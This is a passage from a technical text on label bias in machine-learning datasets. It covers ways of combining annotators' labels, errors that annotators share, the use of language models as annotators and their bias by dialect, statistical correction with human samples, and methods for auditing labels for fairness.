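The probability that the post breaks the rule is 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.032), or 68%, whereas a majority vote would label it harmless. The Dawid–Skene method gives less weight to Ben's and Carla's "harmless" labels because they often miss violations.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining labels in a simulation with twelve annotators. Two were usually wrong, and all twelve missed positives more often than they wrongly flagged negatives. With three labels per item, a majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and the Dawid–Skene method recovered 88.1%. Weighting each annotator's vote by overall reliability was no better than the majority vote, because a single weight can't reflect that an annotator's "no" is less trustworthy than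 their "yes". In another simulation, where errors were equally likely in both directions and no annotator was usually wrong, the advantage of Dawid–Skene fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when several annotators label the same items and probably have their own systematic biases. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which takes the difficulty of each item into account. The chance that an annotator labels an item correctly is

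1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, even a very able annotator is nearly guessing.

### Errors that annotators share

All these calculations assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Now suppose that they all misread the same 15% of posts in a certain dialect, because those posts use a friendly expression that none of them knows. On every other post, each annotator still errs independently 20% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

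| Annotators per post | Posts in other dialects | Posts in this dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 16.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 15% |

Adding annotators makes the labels more accurate for both dialects, but it doesn't remove any of the error the annotators share, and the gap between the dialects grows from 12 percentage points to 15. Because the annotators all agree on the misread posts, the labels on those posts would look like the most reliable in the dataset.

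The Dawid–Skene method doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. If every annotator flags the same harmless posts, the method will label those posts as violations. Suppose the team then adds one annotator who knows the dialect and correctly leaves the posts unflagged. Because she disagrees with the others, the method will estimate that she misses violations and give her judgement less weight. GLAD has the same weakness, because it estimates that posts on which everyone agrees are easy to label.

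Errors are often related without being identical. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this case. It was written for AI systems that vote on an answer, but the mathematics applies equally to people. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

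p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If annotators' judgements are uncorrelated, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If they have a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty annotators provide about as much information as four independent ones, and adding more can never provide more information than five independent ones would.

Adding annotators is a good remedy when they are skilled enough on each kind of item. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proves that, under this condition, the difference between groups' rates of positive labels approaches the true difference as a team adds annotators. Annotators don't meet the condition on a post that everyone misreads. When the condition isn't met, the team needs different annotators, better information about the posts, or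 a comparison with known answers.

### One answer or several

Voting and the Dawid–Skene method both assume that each item has a correct label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, describes how researchers came to question that assumption. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in an item rather than an annotator's error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings. Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation".

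Researchers who want to keep the disagreement between annotators call their approach perspectivism. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which keeps every annotator's label in the dataset, from a strong version, which also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models.

Treating one label as correct is easiest to justify when someone has to apply a rule. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and two users who write the same thing in the same circumstances deserve the same treatment. If the platform's policy defines hate speech, an annotator who departs from the definition because they dislike it isn't offering another valid interpretation of the policy.

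Much disagreement is also error. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a paper on how one sentence relates to the next, notes that people may give different labels because they misunderstood the text. A dataset that keeps every label keeps these mistakes too. Some sincere opinions don't deserve weight either. People with stronger racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less racist, and a model that learns from their labels may let more of those posts through.

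By contrast, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that a majority vote suppresses minority views, including those of the people an abusive post targets. They have the most at stake and may understand the post better. If 13% of a pool belongs to the targeted group and the team picks three annotators at random for each post, members of the group will be the majority on only about 5% of posts. With five annotators the figure is about 2%, so paying for more annotators per post gives the group even less influence.

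A majority label also discards how much the annotators agreed. A post that six of ten annotators flagged gets the same label as one that all ten flagged, though a platform might want to send the first to a human reviewer. A model trained to predict the share of annotators who flagged each post can distinguish the two.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, surveying opinions and enforcing one standard. Even when a team needs a single decision, it makes sense to store every annotator's label, because the individual labels can't be recovered from the majority. Keeping disagreement doesn't fix errors that all the annotators share, though, because if they all misread a harmless post, their labels will agree.

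The harder question is whose judgement should count in a platform's decisions. Gupta and colleagues trained a model to predict how each group of annotators would judge a post about each targeted group. The platform can then weight these predictions, for instance to give priority to the targeted group's view. The model has one part for each annotator group and one for each targeted group, and adds their outputs. With six groups of each kind, it needs 12 parts instead of 36. Training a separate part for every combination would require too much data, since some combinations make up only about 1% of the labels.

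This approach improved predictions on two datasets of toxic comments, and it requires only each annotator's group membership. But it can't determine what the weights should be. Members of a targeted group may also disagree, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did, and giving priority to the group's average view would then still override some members' judgements.

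## Using models to produce labels

Paying several people to label every item is slow and expensive, so many teams now use a model for some or all of the work. Teams often give a language model a prompt in place of the annotators' instructions, usually with a definition, some examples and the item to label. Another common method is to run a specialised model, such as one that outlines tumours on scans, and use its output as the labels. In either case, people may correct the labels afterwards.

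*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on language models as annotators in social science. Of these, 85 recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 disregarded the need to validate the labels.

### Consistent labels can be consistently wrong

Fatigue doesn't affect a language model's labels, and the model may give a post the same label every time. But if it labels one group's friendly expression as an insult, it will repeat that error in every run.

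Using several models may not help either, because they can share errors. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models 3,728 test items about hate speech. All four were wrong on 26 items, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Most of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of groups that the test's definition of hate speech doesn't cover. A majority vote would have kept all 26 errors.

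Reiter and colleagues measured how much language models' labels depend on the design of the task. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers kept the definitions the same but used 12 task designs, which varied in three ways:

- The model answered the two questions separately, or together in either order.
- Each prompt contained one tweet or six.
- The prompt did or did not ask for a confidence score.

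Each design was run three times with each model. The median agreement beyond chance was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs, and only 0.54 with the majority label from human annotators. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

Reiter and colleagues use the term "instrument uncertainty" for the variation that comes from the choice of model and task design. The table shows how the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, grows as each source of variation is added.

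| Variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Also task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

With all sources of variance included, the total is 77 times the variance from sampling alone for offensive language and 111 times for hate speech. A team that only repeats its chosen prompt would see almost none of this extra variance. No standard adjustment would remove it, because the same change can have opposite effects on different models. For example, putting six tweets in a prompt raised the rate of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four.

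Human annotators are also sensitive to task design, but their reactions don't predict those of models. Among designs that didn't ask for confidence, the standard deviation of the estimated rate was 1.4 times as large for models as for people on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech. This comparison is rough because the people and the models had different sets of designs. Stronger evidence is that asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points for people but raised it by 2.7 points for models.

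The study covers two subjective tasks and leaves out some major model families, including Claude and Gemini. It shows that the overall rates are unstable, but it doesn't show that the labels favour any group of authors, because it didn't compare groups.

### Discarding low-confidence labels

Reiter and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence in a label is better at predicting whether the model will repeat the label than whether a person would give the same one. Dropping the labels a model is less confident in may therefore not remove the ones a person would disagree with. The study compared stated confidence with how often the labels agreed with other labels. The average mismatch was 5 to 6 percentage points for agreement with the same model under another design, but 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual person.

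Low confidence scores can help a team find unstable labels. GPT-5.4's scores distinguished tweets whose labels changed between designs from those whose labels didn't with an accuracy measure of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weakest model reached about 0.7. But low confidence won't reveal a label that is stable and wrong. In Wang and Song's study, 84% of one model's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. They also found no systematic difference between groups in how confident the models were when wrong, so a confidence threshold would not remove a bias against one group.

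Confidence also depends on the task design. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, so a fixed threshold would discard more tweets. Asking for a score raised the rate of offensive labels by 2.3 points. If one group's posts are more often ambiguous, discarding low-confidence labels would remove a larger share of that group's posts, which would add sampling bias.

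### Errors by dialect, language and group

There is good evidence that language models label text differently depending on its dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* used pairs of texts with the same content in two dialects, and found that 18 of 19 models gave higher toxicity ratings to the African American English version. On average, models called that version toxic 9 percentage points more often than the standard version, and angry 15 points more often. They called it professional 77 points less often, though some people may consider standard grammar part of a professional tone.

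The study also inserted names associated with different ethnic groups into otherwise identical texts. Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and the effect on hiring was reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, but rated people who wrote in African American English as less hireable, by 31 points. An auditor who tested only names could conclude that the models favour Black applicants. The dialect experiment used just 35 pairs of texts and had no human ratings for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the models are more biased than people.

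The problem can also affect reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it which answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English.

Labels can also depend on whom a text is about. Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates and changed only the group that each sentence mentioned. All four models they tested had a balanced accuracy above 95%, which would pass most checks. Yet one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The other two had small gaps or none. A model that missed "I really can't stand women like you" explained it as personal dislike of an individual,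 but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce these gaps. It also raised one model's excess rate of missed statements about immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. These results come from artificial sentences and four models by Chinese companies, so the size of the gaps may differ for other text and models.

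The errors vary between languages too. *Universal NER v2* (2026) compares how people and language models mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than the human annotators did. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, which used YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 14% to 49% more comments sexist than the majority of native speakers did. Many of the comments it wrongly flagged were religious advice about modest dress, which the annotators mostly didn't consider sexist. All five models in that study scored lowest on Egyptian Arabic, but different annotators labelled each dialect, so the Egyptian annotators may have had a different standard.

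These errors don't all go in the same direction. Models were too strict with one dialect and too lenient about abuse of women, so a team can't assume that a result for one model, task or group applies to its own.

### Machine-drawn outlines of tumours

Specialised models can have the same problem. The study of breast cancer scans by Parikh and colleagues compared a program's outlines with those of 16 expert radiologists, and counted an outline as high quality only if it overlapped closely with the experts'. The program produced high-quality outlines for patients aged 40 or under at about 70% of the rate for the oldest patients. But age explained only about 1% of the variation in outline quality, so someone checking individual scans could easily miss the pattern.

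Testing a new model against these machine-made outlines made the gap between the youngest and oldest patients look 40% larger than it was, and training on them widened the real gap by 66%. Compared with training on expert outlines, training on the machine-made ones lowered the overlap score about twice as much for the youngest patients (0.051) as for the oldest (0.025).

A smaller gap remained with expert labels, and neither of the two tests of its cause is conclusive. The test of label quality swapped in the program's outlines only where they were already good. The test of representation gave each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases, but the researchers judged difficulty largely by how well the program had outlined each tumour, so they may not have balanced other kinds of difficulty. Better labels would probably remove the extra gap that the program's outlines caused, but not the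 gap that remained with expert labels.

### When people correct the model

People who correct a model's labels should catch obvious mistakes, but their labels are no longer independent of the model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Some of the workers saw labels suggested by a language model. These workers were no faster, but they were more confident. They often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels.

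When the researchers used these assisted labels as the correct answers, the language model's measured performance rose, although the model hadn't changed. Some suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they had overlooked, so not every changed label was necessarily wrong. Still, the labels used to test a model should come from people who haven't seen its output.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people's attitudes towards AI were a better predictor of how well they worked with its suggestions than demographic factors were. Choosing reviewers from varied backgrounds may therefore not prevent them from relying too much on the model.

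### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

A team that wants to know how common something is can combine many cheap model labels with a small random sample of human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest formula for this method, called prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(Ỹⱼ − Hⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of all items that the model labels positive, and m is the number of items in the human sample. For item j in that sample, Ỹⱼ is the model's label and Hⱼ is the human label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The formula subtracts the model's average error on the sample from p̂.

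Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts from each of two groups, and people label a further 200 random posts from each without seeing the model's labels.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the model flags | 30% | 18% |
| Sampled posts that only the model flags | 24 | 6 |
| Sampled posts that only people flag | 4 | 10 |
| Model's average error | (24 − 4)/200 = +10 points | (6 − 10)/200 = −2 points |
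| Corrected rate | 20% | 20% |

The apparent gap of 12 points disappears when the team corrects each group separately. If the team pooled the two samples, the average error would be +4 points, and subtracting that from both rates would leave the gap unchanged.

The margin of error is

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + s²/m)

where n is the number of posts with only a model label and s is the standard deviation of the differences Ỹⱼ − Hⱼ. It comes to about 5.1 points for A and 4.0 for B. With the 200 human labels alone, it would be 5.5 points for each group, so the 10,000 model labels add little precision for A, where the model makes more errors.

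*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, both in the overall rate and in the correction. A weight of 0 removes the model's labels from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, a weight of about 0.57 would reduce A's margin to 4.2 points.

With enough human labels, a well-chosen weight never makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. With few human labels, the weight can make the estimate less precise because the team has to estimate it from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between model and human labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is now the number of human labels. With 27 human labels, the correlation has to be at least 0.2.

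*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) names design-based supervised learning as the other main method of this kind. This method also measures the model's errors on a sample labeled by humans, and it weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection. A team can therefore sample more heavily from a small group, as long as it records those chances.

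*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) uses a similar idea to estimate how different groups of annotators rate texts. The method collects more human labels from the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst. When GPT-5.2 rated politeness, its predictions were worst for people aged 50 and over. Collecting an average of 12 labels from this group instead of 9 reduced the error in its estimated rating from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The average error across all age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 points, because the method collected fewer labels from the other groups.

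Correction can also make a study more likely to miss real differences between groups. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 language models. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Correction methods reduced false findings to the expected level but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. A small sample of human labels may be enough to show that the model's labels are unreliable but too small to establish whether the groups differ.

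The formula corrects the estimated rate but leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example, the team would know that the model flags too many of A's posts, but not which of the unsampled posts it flagged wrongly. A new model trained on those labels would still learn the errors.

### When the human sample is biased

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the true rate in group B is 20%, but the annotators also flag a tenth of B's harmless posts because they don't know the dialect. The corrected rate would be 28%, which is the true 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%. A better model wouldn't help, because the correction would still move the estimate to the annotators' rate. In simulations with errors in the human labels, *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) found that existing corrections did not improve as the model's predictions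 became more accurate.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated annotators who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. Corrections based on the majority label from two annotators gave estimates far below the true effect of 1, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained it.

Their remedy adds a second correction. An expert reviews a random subset of the items the annotators labeled. The team uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. Where the annotators' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the items the expert had reviewed.

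The expert can concentrate on items where the annotators disagree but must also review some where they agree, to catch mistakes they all make. The method can't remove the expert's own bias, so an expert who misreads the dialect in the same way as the annotators would leave group B's estimate at 28%.

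## Testing a dataset for label bias

Ordinary fairness tests on a finished model can miss label bias entirely. In the online course example, groups A and B each had 1,000 students and 300 finishers, but lost certificates left 100 of B's finishers with a negative label. If a model reproduces the labels exactly, testing it against those labels gives a true positive rate of 100% and no false positives in both groups. Its true positive rate among students who actually finished is 100% for A and 67% for B, although only 5% of all the labels are wrong.

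Comparing the model's acceptance rates does show a difference, 30% of A against 20% of B, but the groups might really have differed by that much. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky object to judging labellers by such rates in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, because the rates don't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of label bias, even when the test labels are sound. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of women's positive labels in the Adult data, the gap in true positive rates more than doubled, but the balanced accuracy of logistic regression fell only from 77% to 76%. A case study in *Medicine After Death* (Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen, 2025) showed that fairness measures and tools that explain a model's predictions can both lead developers to the wrong diagnosis and remedy when labels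 are systematically biased.

### How many hidden positives would change the result

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) worked out how much label bias it would take to overturn a finding about fairness. Their main example is COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest and the construct is reoffending. They use α for the share of a group who reoffend without an arrest. In the example above, the equivalent share for B is 10%.

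They assume that there are no wrongful arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete, so α measures how many more reoffenders are missing from the records of white defendants. Nobody knows α or who the hidden reoffenders are. But for any assumed α, the true error rates must lie between two extremes, one where the model flagged all the hidden reoffenders as high risk and one where it flagged none of them:

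(FP − H)/(FP + TN − H) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP/(FP + TN − H)

FN/(FN + TP + H) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + H)/(FN + TP + H)

H is the number of hidden reoffenders, and the other letters are the counts of false and true positives and negatives according to the records. The limits hold as long as FP and TN are both at least H.

For white defendants, COMPAS had a measured false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical white defendants, 400 of whom have a new arrest. It uses an assumed α of 12%, the value at which white and Black defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend equally often.

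| | Measured | If the model flagged all 120 hidden reoffenders | If it flagged none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% | 60% |

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues show that these gaps would not necessarily close if both groups really reoffended equally often, although some people had attributed the gaps to different rearrest rates. Under that assumption, the gap in false positive rates would be the same or smaller for reoffending than for arrest only if COMPAS had flagged at most 23% of the white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested. The gap in false negative rates would be the same or smaller only if COMPAS had flagged at least 52% of them. These conditions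 can't both hold, so at least one gap would be wider for reoffending than for arrest. The researchers think 52% is unlikely, because COMPAS would have to be at least as good at spotting these hidden reoffenders as it is at spotting those the police caught.

Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that it was well calibrated: Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. This finding is fragile too. With an α of 4%, the tool could fail a standard calibration test, and an α of 7% might be enough to make it fail regardless of the hidden reoffenders' scores. In a test that compared rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden reoffenders at level 8 were enough to make it fail.

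These calculations show the effect of a given amount of bias, but they don't estimate how much there is. The direction of the bias is also an assumption. In the police records discussed earlier, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, so for those crimes the hidden reoffenders may more often be Black.

### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct way to measure label bias is to check some of the labels. A team draws a random sample from each group and has experts relabel it without seeing the original labels. It then compares the groups' label error rates, ε⁺ for missed positives and ε⁻ for false positives. The sample has to include items with both labels, because a team that checked only B's recorded positives would never find the 100 missing ones.

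The size of the sample depends on the difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates the team expects in the two groups. For ε⁺, n is the number of true positives, so the team has to divide it by the base rate to find how many items to relabel.

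| ε⁺ in the two groups | True positives needed per group | Items per group, 30% base rate | Items per group, 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 650 | 3,900 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 2,300 | 13,700 |

When positives are rare, the team can save work by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, for example among items that are labeled negative but get a high score from a model. The weighting from design-based supervised learning then corrects for the uneven sampling, as long as every item has some chance of being selected.

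Experts' mistakes can look like label bias. Suppose the original labels are perfect and the experts are wrong on a random 5% of items. In a group of 1,000 with a 30% base rate, the experts will mark 320 items positive, 35 of them wrongly, so ε⁺ will appear to be 11%. If the base rate is 5%, they will mark 95 items positive, half of them wrongly, and ε⁺ will appear to be 50%. A second expert should therefore review the items on which the first expert and the original label disagree, without knowing which label came from whom.

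Sometimes a team has expert labels only for items that its annotators never saw. Dong and colleagues propose a way to use them to rank annotators by bias:

1. Train a separate model on each annotator's past labels, so that it imitates that annotator.
2. Adjust each model's threshold for each group until the ratio of the model's positives to the annotator's own is the same everywhere. This is meant to remove bias that the training added.
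3. Run the models on the items with expert labels and compare their true positive rates between groups.

In simulations based on four datasets, with 400 expert labels per group, this method ranked annotators as well as or better than comparing their rates of positive labels. It doesn't measure how biased each annotator is, and it works only if the models capture how the annotators decide, which is easier with simulated annotators than with real ones.

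Relabelling by experts can't reveal errors that they share with the original annotators. It can also miss a gap between what the label measures and what it is meant to measure, such as the gap between the cost of care and the need for it.

### Comparing a later outcome

Comparing labels with a later outcome can reveal a poorly chosen target as well as wrongly recorded labels, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the process that produced the labels. The test is whether people with the same label or score fare equally well in each group. The audit of the care management algorithm compared the illnesses of patients in different groups who had the same risk score. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* found, using a synthetic health insurance dataset, that evaluating a model against a biased proxy can hide unfairness that evaluating it against the true label would reveal.

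With a numerical score, an analyst can fit the model

log-odds of the outcome = constant + a × score + b × group

and test whether b is zero. If it isn't, the same score means different things in the two groups.

A yes-or-no label is harder to test this way. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease in everyone whose severity is at least 5 out of 10. If the diagnosed patients average 8 in group A and 6 in group B, a larger share of A's patients will end up in hospital, even though the doctors applied the same standard to both groups. A better test compares people close to the cut-off.

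Bakalar and colleagues do this for models by estimating the share of posts at the decision threshold that actually break the rule. Few posts have exactly that score, so they use posts just above and below it. They fit a straight line to these posts, giving the closest ones the most weight, and take the line's value at the threshold as their estimate. A simple average would be too low because most posts in that range have scores in its lower part.

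The later outcome can also be biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But if 6.9% of white reoffenders and no Black reoffenders had avoided arrest, the difference could disappear. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest records would make the scores less accurate at predicting reoffending. The label can also change the outcome, as when a high score brings a patient extra care.

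### Separating skill from strictness

If annotators have labelled some items with known answers, signal detection theory can help explain their errors. Psychologists developed this model of decision-making in the 1940s and 1950s, and an early use was studying how people read radar signals. Bakalar and colleagues apply it to their moderation labels, treating the policy expert's judgements as the known answers.

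Error rates alone don't show whether annotators apply the same standard to different groups. In an example from the same paper, a doctor treats every patient whose risk of cancer is above 20%. This threshold misses 22% of cancers in women but 43% in men, because a larger share of the men with cancer are in low-risk categories.

Signal detection theory assumes that an annotator forms an impression of how bad a post is and flags it if the impression exceeds a threshold t. Impressions of harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0. Those of violating posts follow a curve of the same width centred on d′, which measures skill, since the further apart the curves are, the easier the posts are to tell apart. Both numbers follow from the error rates:

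t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard bell curve into a position on it. If φ is the share of posts that break the rule, a post exactly at the annotator's threshold is violating with probability

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

This probability shows how the annotator weighs the two kinds of error. Someone who considers a missed violation c times as bad as a wrong flag should flag a post when the probability that it breaks the rule exceeds 1/(1 + c). In the table, 30% of each group's posts break the rule.

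| Author's group | Harmless posts flagged | Violating posts missed | Skill, d′ | Threshold, t | Probability at the threshold, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2.1 | 1.28 | 41% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.84 | 21% |
| C | 16% | 42% | 1.2 | 0.99 | 41% |

Annotators distinguish B's posts as well as A's but are stricter with B, so the team should look at the guidelines or at individual annotators who are too strict. Bakalar and colleagues cite evidence that people change their thresholds in response to incentives. Annotators are as strict with C as with A but have more trouble understanding C's posts, so they may need more context or better knowledge of the dialect.

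This test and a comparison of ε⁺ and ε⁻ measure different things. If only 10% of a group's posts broke the rule and annotators had the same error rates as for A, p would be 15%, so the annotators would seem much stricter with that group. By the definition used here, those labels would have no bias, because the error rates are equal. Error rates are the better test of training labels, since they determine how far the recorded base rates are from the true ones. Signal detection is more useful for finding the cause of a difference.

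The two bell curves are also a simplification. If the posts are a mix of obviously harmless, obviously violating and truly ambiguous ones, the curves won't fit and the estimates will be wrong. A low d′ may mean that the posts are difficult, or that annotators care less about mistakes that affect one group and rush through its posts. Bakalar and colleagues suggest that recording how long each decision takes could eventually help to distinguish these causes.

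### Changing only the group

A randomised experiment can detect bias without any correct labels. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues) uses data from a study in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants had comparable skills and experience but differed in age. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the design made the age groups comparable in other respects, age explains the gap, and nobody has to decide which applicants deserved a call.

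Sariola and colleagues then trained models to predict callbacks. Equalising the age groups' callback rates in the training data seemed to make a model fair by the usual measures. To check this, they estimated how age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then changed the test labels for which age had probably been decisive until both groups had the same callback rate. Measured against these corrected labels, the disparity was about 10%. When they altered the data to resemble an ordinary, unrandomised hiring record, the usual measures could make a model that discriminated against older applicants seem to discriminate against younger ones.

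The experiment measures the gap between the groups but can't show which callbacks were wrong. Employers may have called too many young applicants, too few older ones, or both. The correction changes equal numbers of labels in each direction, but that split is a guess. No one can add randomisation to a dataset after it has been collected, but a team that is still collecting labels can run a similar test by showing different annotators the same post with different information about its author, as Sap and colleagues did with dialect and race.

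### Testing a range of assumptions

If a team has none of this evidence, it can still calculate how much its conclusions depend on the labels being right. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides software for this. The user draws a causal diagram of how the label errors arise and sets a limit on the share of labels that could be wrong. The software then finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure compatible with the data. In the example at the start of this section, a limit of 5% would be enough for that range to include the real gap of 33 points.

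The researchers applied the method to 14 datasets that are common in fairness research, using three types of model. Comparisons of acceptance rates, which don't use the labels, were the most robust measure, and comparisons of how often a prediction proves correct were the most fragile. One model had been trained on the Adult data to have equal error rates. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing, the gap could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, but it means the audit result alone could not rule out extreme unfairness.

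Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. If a reoffender's chance of avoiding arrest in the COMPAS data depended only on race, the measured false negative rate for white defendants, 48%, would be correct, as with the randomly lost certificates. But neighbourhood or criminal record may also affect the chance of arrest. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security, and advise starting with as few as possible. A small relabelling study is a good way to choose a realistic limit.

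The same approach can work for a single person. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes a search for a few training labels that would change that person's prediction if flipped. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels out of 10,000. The method instead ranks labels by their estimated effect on the prediction and by how similarly the network processes the person in the training example and the person being tested. It then flips the highest-ranked labels and retrains the model. In tests on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets, flipping a small number of labels could reverse predictions. A reversal shows that the prediction depends on those labels, but not that any of them is wrong.

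### Searching for wrong labels with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's error on one item would change if a particular training item had more weight. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, use them to look for wrong labels. The influence of training item j on test item k is

−∇Lₖ × H⁻¹ × ∇Lⱼ

where L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with the model's parameters, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model. A positive score means that item j makes the prediction for item k worse. The researchers average each training item's scores over all the test items that the model gets wrong, and treat the items with the highest averages as suspicious.

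They first tried this on about 11,800 images of handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling a random 20% of the nines as fours. At one cut-off, the method found almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged 0.4% of the correct ones. About 96% of the flagged images would therefore have been mislabelled, so checking them by hand would be very efficient.

The results were weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had a wrong label, compared with all ten in a similar example from the digits. One possible reason is that the researchers calculated H only for the last layer of the network to save computing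 time.

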